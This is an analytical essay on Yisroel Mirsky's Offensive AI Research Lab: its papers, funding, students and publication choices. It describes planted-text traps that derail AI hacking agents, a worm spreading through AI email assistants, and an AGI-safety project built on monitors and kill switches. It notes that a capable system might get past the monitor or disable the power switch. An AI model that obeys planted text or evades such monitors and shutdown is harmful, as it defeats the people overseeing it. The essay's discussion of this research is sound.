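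The main experiment used PentestGPT, an AI tool for penetration testing (breaking into a system with permission to find its weaknesses). It ran on GPT-4o and attacked 11 practice machines, three times each with the defences and three times without. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues planted ten items on each defended machine, and the agent never broke in. The abstract presents this as a 100% success rate for the defences. But the agent broke into only seven of the 11 machines without them, so the result is partly due to a weak attacker.

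The researchers also tried agents that knew about the traps. A warning in the agent's instructions cut the average trap's success rate from 84% to 1%, but the agent then rejected 94% of harmless items as well, which made it useless for hacking. The most balanced attacker combined several detectors by majority vote. It wrongly rejected 25% of harmless items, and each trap still worked 14.19% of the time. If $p$ is the chance that one trap works and $n$ is the number of traps the agent meets, the chance that at least one works is:

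$$P = 1-(1-p)^n$$

With ten traps, that comes to about 78%. The formula assumes that the traps work independently, but an agent that recognises one fake note will probably recognise the next, so the true figure may well be lower.

All the models in these tests came out in 2024. According to Happe and colleagues, one hacking tool's success rate rose 16- to 25-fold with the models released around November 2025. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues expect their defences to last because the weaknesses they exploit come from how LLMs are built and trained. That is plausible for false information, since any intruder has to act on what it finds in the defender's network, but less plausible for trapping a model in a loop between three files. A test on GPT-4o also can't show whether the traps would stop GPT-6.2 Astra, which broke into the UK's hardest test network in every run.

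### What a published attack teaches

Much of this research is dual-use, meaning it can serve attackers as well as defenders. Mirsky and his co-authors acknowledged in their study of threats to organisations that people can use defensive tools to attack. For example, the text tricks in *Cloak, Honey, Trap* that derail a criminal's agent could also derail a company's.

According to Happe and colleagues, AI makes the problem worse. A biological weapon requires an expensive laboratory, but anyone can copy software for almost nothing, and an AI agent lets people with little skill use it. A study that makes attacks cheaper can therefore do harm even if it contains no new science. They expect AI hacking agents to favour attackers in the short term and suggest that review boards could assess the riskiest security models before publication.

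In *Responsible Development of Offensive AI*, Marinelli (2025) judged AI-powered malware "too dangerous to justify". Marinelli repeated other researchers' experiment with a worm that spreads through AI email assistants, and reported that the worm still worked on a newer model. Security researchers already know that people can manipulate these models, so Marinelli argued that they should work on defences before building stronger attacks. Marinelli was more favourable to agents that solve hacking puzzles, because they help organisations find their own flaws.

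The objection also applies to some of what the Offensive AI Research Lab publishes, although the worm wasn't the lab's work. The lab's *Publications* page lists methods for stealing datasets and copying AI models, alongside the defences.

Security researchers have argued since the 1990s about whether to publish a flaw at once, which forces companies to act, or to tell the company first. The lab has told companies first. In April 2025, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues warned Meta, Mistral and TII, the maker of the Falcon models, about rare strings of text that make some models produce nonsense. They planned to withhold the strings until a month after publication. Weiss and colleagues also contacted vendors before releasing their preprint, but were still in talks with them when it came out. Telling the company first works best when one company controls the faulty product. There is nobody to notify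 about a general method of copying AI models, and no company can recall every copy of a model that people have already downloaded.

Mirsky and his co-authors also advised researchers to state the implications of their work. Doing so takes little effort and may make authors think harder about misuse, but criminals can still read the rest of the paper.

*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) made a stronger case for attack research. An attacker can download a model, remove its safety training and try thousands of targets at so little cost that a few successes cover all the failures. The safeguards on commercial models don't prevent this. Defenders therefore need to attack their own systems first, using AI agents, to learn what to fix. But Zhuo and colleagues would keep these agents inside monitored test networks and share only what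 defensive agents need. Their argument supports finding attacks first much more than publishing them in full.

Ayzenshteyn and colleagues released their code, data and practice machines, arguing that secrecy doesn't last and that public scrutiny helps defenders more. Their argument is easier to accept for a tool that plants traps than for one that breaks in. Among the lab's attacks, *What Was Your Prompt?* has the best justification, because the leak already existed and the companies responsible could reduce it.

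### When the danger is the AI itself

Mirsky's next project, AGI-Safety, also covers AI that might do harm without any criminal behind it. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI with human-level abilities across many kinds of task. Mirsky won a Starting Grant for the project in the European Research Council's 2025 call. The grant is worth €1.5 million over five years, according to Ben-Gurion University's *Dr. Yisroel Mirsky awarded prestigious ERC grant to safeguard future AI systems*.

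*Pioneering safety mechanisms for artificial general intelligence*, a public project summary in CORDIS, the European Union's database of the research it funds, describes three layers of safeguards. Proactive safeguards, such as training a model to refuse harmful requests, come before anything goes wrong. The project would add active safeguards, which detect and correct "harmful thoughts" while the system runs, and reactive ones, such as kill switches, which contain or shut down a system after everything else has failed. The summary doesn't define "thoughts", which could mean the reasoning a model writes out or the activity inside its network.

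The proposal's premises are that AGI will arrive soon and that current safeguards are insufficient for it. The summary includes no argument for the forecast about AGI. The claim about safeguards has some support, at least where people misuse AI, since Zhuo and colleagues point to research in which a little extra training undid a model's safety training. The project doesn't depend entirely on the forecast, because Mirsky also wants it to make current AI more secure.

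According to the proposal, preliminary data suggest that the new safeguards are feasible and could outperform existing ones, but the public summary contains neither the data nor any results. In January 2026, the lab's selected publications included no paper on AGI safety. Work may still have begun, since the list is only a selection and the grant runs for five years.

The lab's original argument needs changing when the AI itself may be the danger. Criminals may use AI no matter what researchers do, but an AGI will exist only if a developer builds one. The developer can delay the AGI, limit what it can do or decide not to release it.

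Defenders can't see inside a criminal's agent, so they have to leave text for it to find, whereas a company running its own model can monitor what happens inside it, block an action or cut the power. But a capable system might learn to get past the monitor or disable the power switch. The proposal includes research on making the safeguards "immutable", so that nobody can bypass them.

Defenders can more easily stop a criminal's AI agent if it treats every planted note as true, but the same weakness makes a company's own agent easier for an outsider to hijack. Making AI safer could therefore mean removing the flaw that much of *Cloak, Honey, Trap* depends on.

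## The lab's people, funding and place in the university

Mirsky won the European grant in his own name, but his lab is part of Cyber@Ben-Gurion University (CBG), the university's cybersecurity research centre. Yuval Elovici, who co-supervised Mirsky's doctorate, heads the centre.

### Inside the research centre

Ben-Gurion University's *Labs* lists three other labs at CBG. Asaf Shabtai runs one on the Internet of Things, where researchers detect attacks launched from hijacked devices and look for flaws in the devices. Nir Nissim founded another to study malware. Yossi Oren's lab specialises in hardware. Its researchers extract secrets from a device by measuring its power use, heat, vibration or electromagnetic emissions, and propose defences.

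Mirsky's research overlaps with all three. Shabtai co-wrote the Kitsune paper. DeepReflect was a tool for analysing malware, which Nissim studies using machine learning. The attack on AI assistants' encrypted replies used a side channel, and Oren's lab works on side channels in hardware. Mirsky's group differs in starting with AI as the attacker's weapon or target, rather than in using machine learning.

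The centre has close ties to Deutsche Telekom, the German telecommunications company. According to Ben-Gurion University's *meet the team*, Shabtai has led projects since 2005 with money from Deutsche Telekom, Israeli ministries and security companies. Elovici directs both CBG and the company's research laboratories at the university, and Oleg Brodt heads research and development for both. CBG is now the umbrella organisation for all the university's cybersecurity research and its work with industry. Its director of operations, Yehudith Naftalovich, coordinates several labs and handles budgets, contracts and staffing, so a small lab can share an administration it would struggle to pay for alone.

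Mirsky spoke publicly for the centre while he was still a doctoral student. In 2016 the cybersecurity podcast CyberWire took on Ben-Gurion as an academic partner, and Mirsky introduced the centre to its listeners. "Ben-Gurion University is the center of cyberspace security here in Israel," he said, as quoted in Americans for Ben-Gurion University's *An Interview With a Cyber Security Researcher* (2016). His claim was promotional and was republished by a charity that supports the university, so it is weak evidence of how Ben-Gurion compared with other Israeli universities.

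He also talked about the partnership with Deutsche Telekom and the Israeli army's planned move to the Negev, the desert region around Be'er Sheva. An army moving nearby could bring the university more trained recruits and more research contracts, but that isn't evidence about the lab's work, because the lab didn't exist when he spoke. Shabtai and Rami Puzis, another researcher at the centre, have led projects funded by Israel's defence ministry, but those weren't Mirsky's projects.

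### A new faculty and a permanent post

Mirsky's academic post is separate from his place in CBG. He joined the staff of the Department of Software and Information Systems Engineering, which the university merged with its computer science department in the summer of 2025 to form the Stein Faculty of Computer and Information Science. The faculty has five research institutes. According to the university, a gift from the Schulich Foundation is meant to help the faculty hire staff, do more research and offer more scholarships, but it isn't clear whether Mirsky's lab will get any of it.

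Mirsky is in the Institute for Software, Systems, and Security (S³), according to his current staff page, Ben-Gurion University's *Yisroel Mirsky*. He does not belong to either of the two institutes that specialise in AI, one in its foundations and the other in its applications. S³ suits his approach to AI safety, since his European project borrows its methods from cybersecurity.

Mirsky gave the institute's first seminar, titled "Offensive AI: The Dark Side of Intelligent Systems", on 25 November 2025. The abstract in Ben-Gurion University's *S³ Seminar* (2025) covers ways to copy AI models and extract their data, side-channel leaks, deepfakes, and scams that language models carry out by voice or chat. It doesn't mention artificial general intelligence, although he had won the grant to study its safety less than three months before, so he was evidently still presenting offensive AI to colleagues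 as his subject.

The seminar notice lists him as a tenured senior lecturer. Ben-Gurion University's announcement of the European grant calls him a "tenured Assistant Professor", which is the same rank in American terms. His own site, *Yisroel Mirsky*, and CBG's team page still describe him as a tenure-track lecturer, meaning that he doesn't yet have a permanent post. Those descriptions are older, and the two 2025 notices agree with each other, so his post is almost certainly permanent.

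### Students and co-authors

The lab's author lists show how Mirsky's role has changed. He was first author of the Kitsune and CT-GAN papers. Of the ten papers from 2023 to 2025 on the lab's *Publications* page, he is last author of nine and first author of only one, *VulChecker*, which came out of his time at Georgia Tech. In computer security, the first author has usually done most of the work, and the last is often the supervisor.

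| First author | Co-authors besides Mirsky | Subject | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lior Yasur | Guy Frankovits, Fred Grabovski | Testing suspicious callers | 2023 |
| Guy Amit | Moshe Levy | Stealing training data | 2024 |
| Roy Weiss | Daniel Ayzenshteyn, Guy Amit | Guessing AI assistants' encrypted replies | 2024 |
| Maor Biton Dor | None | Copying AI models | 2024 |
| G. Gressel | R. Pankajakshan | Automating scams with language models | 2024 |
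| Daniel Ayzenshteyn | Roy Weiss | Traps for AI hackers | 2025 |
| Y. Hacmon | K. Gorelik | Deepfake fingerprints | 2025 |
| B. Avraham | None | Altered inputs that fool more than one model | 2025 |
| R. Bokobza | None | A defence against altered inputs | 2025 |

The papers on copying models, automating scams and deepfake fingerprints each had a different first author, and each won a best-paper award at a specialist workshop. These workshops are smaller than the main security conferences.

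Elovici co-wrote *Kitsune*, *CT-GAN* and the three earlier papers on air-gapped computers and emergency calls, but none of the nine listed papers. The list is only a selection, so he and Mirsky may still work together. Still, it suggests that Mirsky now chooses and supervises research without the head of the centre.

At least three of the first authors were master's students in Mirsky's old department when the lab profiled them, according to the Offensive AI Research Lab's *Roy Weiss*, *Daniel Ayzenshteyn* and *Guy Amit*. These profiles have no dates, so they don't show who is still in the lab.

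Amit's is certainly out of date. The profile *Guy Amit* in InfoconDB, a database of conference talks, describes Amit as a doctoral candidate at Ben-Gurion who also works at IBM Research. Amit co-wrote a paper on a method for detecting medical deepfakes that came out in October 2025, but research can take a year or more to reach print, so the paper's date doesn't prove that its authors were still in the lab.

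It is unclear which of the other people in the table belong to the lab. Many are probably students, since Mirsky recruits at master's and doctoral level and most of the papers have only two or three authors. But some may be colleagues at other institutions, so the table is a list of collaborators rather than members. The only person who clearly worked at the lab in the past is a former research intern who writes online as iamsh4shank.

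Several of these teams have published together more than once. Weiss and Ayzenshteyn took turns as first author. Yasur, Grabovski, Amit and Mirsky wrote the paper on detecting medical deepfakes. Levy and Amit worked with Mirsky on a January 2026 paper about the security of AI defences in medical imaging. In line with the lab's promise to pair attack with defence, Hacmon and Gorelik wrote two papers on fingerprints in 2025, one about the threat and the other, with Gressel, about a defence called ProxyPrints.

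Mirsky also has collaborators abroad. Ben-Gurion University's research profile includes a 2025 chapter he wrote with Del Corso, Colantonio and two others on making medical-imaging AI more robust. The profile now lists AI safety first among his interests, ahead of offensive AI.

### Where the money comes from

The Offensive AI Research Lab's main named supporter is the Zuckerman STEM Leadership Program. The lab describes itself on its home page as funded in partnership with the programme, and Mirsky holds the title of Zuckerman Faculty Scholar. According to the programme's announcement, he planned to use the money to recruit master's and doctoral students before Israel's technology companies hired them, buy them computing power and pay for them to present their research abroad. The lab advertises "generous stipends" for suitable students and postdoctoral researchers, without giving amounts.

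A lab like this competes with industry for students. Someone who can break an AI model is useful to any company that sells one, and a master's student may leave soon after learning how to do the research. Amit's career suggests that a student doesn't always have to choose between industry and the university, since Amit worked at IBM Research while doing a doctorate.

When Mirsky joined the faculty, the Zuckerman programme said the lab concentrated on live deepfakes used in scams, such as a caller who uses a child's voice to trick an elderly parent into sending money. The lab has since published on a wider range of topics. Of the nine papers in the table, one is about fake calls and another is about automated scams, while most of the others are about attacks on AI systems or defences against them. The Zuckerman money supports students in general, so it may have given Mirsky more freedom to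 change direction than a grant for a single project would.

The work on testing suspicious callers had a second funder, the U.S.-Israel Energy Center. An American-Israeli foundation called BIRD, short for Binational Industrial Research and Development, manages the energy centre. A likely reason for an energy fund to support research on fake voices is that a cloned voice could deceive a power company employee as easily as a banker. In 2023 Mirsky gave a talk on live deepfakes in a webinar that he lists under BIRD and the American and Israeli energy departments.

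The evidence of Israeli state funding is weaker. In *Research Intern at OffensiveAI Lab (CBG)*, iamsh4shank describes working with Mirsky's team on a machine-learning project "funded by Israel Cyber Array". The intern wrote attacks to test how well an automatic defence worked against opponents who adapt to it. They also extended ART, a free software library for testing the security of AI models, with ways to copy a model or check what was in its training data.

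"Israel Cyber Array" is probably a literal translation of the Hebrew name of the Israel National Cyber Directorate, the government's civilian cybersecurity agency. The claim is plausible, because the Israeli Cyber Security Bureau supported Nissim's malware lab at the same centre. But an intern may not know exactly who funds a project, and one personal web page isn't enough to confirm a government grant.

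The Zuckerman announcement also mentions grants from the US Department of Defense, the Israeli government and several other countries. It links them to Mirsky's postdoctoral research at Georgia Tech on malware and software flaws, so they aren't evidence that a military funds the lab.

The European grant is much better documented. Mirsky's project appears in the European Research Council's *ERC Starting Grants 2025 List of Principal Investigators selected for funding* (4 September 2025). Of the four people at Israeli institutions on the list for physical sciences and engineering, only Mirsky is in the computer science panel. The council called the list provisional, but the project also has an entry in the EU database CORDIS. The grant is €1.5 million over five years, an average of €300,000 a year.

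### Budget, size and publication policy

That average can't be used as an estimate of the lab's budget. The lab's website doesn't list the amounts of the Zuckerman and BIRD funding, and CBG may cover some costs, such as administration, that never appear under the lab's name. Without these figures, we can't tell how much the lab depends on any one funder or how much the European grant will enlarge it.

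The number of members is just as uncertain, and could have been five or fifteen at any one time. Mirsky and fourteen other people wrote the nine papers in the table, but some may have worked elsewhere and others may have left before the last paper came out. Interns and new students may not have published anything yet.

The lack of a written publication policy matters more, because the lab's case for studying attacks depends on how it releases them. On its page *What is Offensive AI?*, the lab says that people should never use AI to cause physical, financial or psychological harm. It gives no rules for when to release an attack's code, how long to wait for a company to fix a flaw, or who decides.

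Its researchers have made these choices separately for each paper. For the study of fake callers, they obtained approval from the university's ethics committee and permission from the 20 volunteers whose voices they cloned. They did not share the trained voice models, to protect the volunteers. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues released the code and data for their traps for AI hackers.

Both decisions are easy to defend. A tool for copying other companies' AI models is a harder case. It could help a thief, but it puts no volunteers at risk, so an ethics committee that mainly protects people who take part in experiments might have no reason to object. That would leave the decision to Mirsky and his students.
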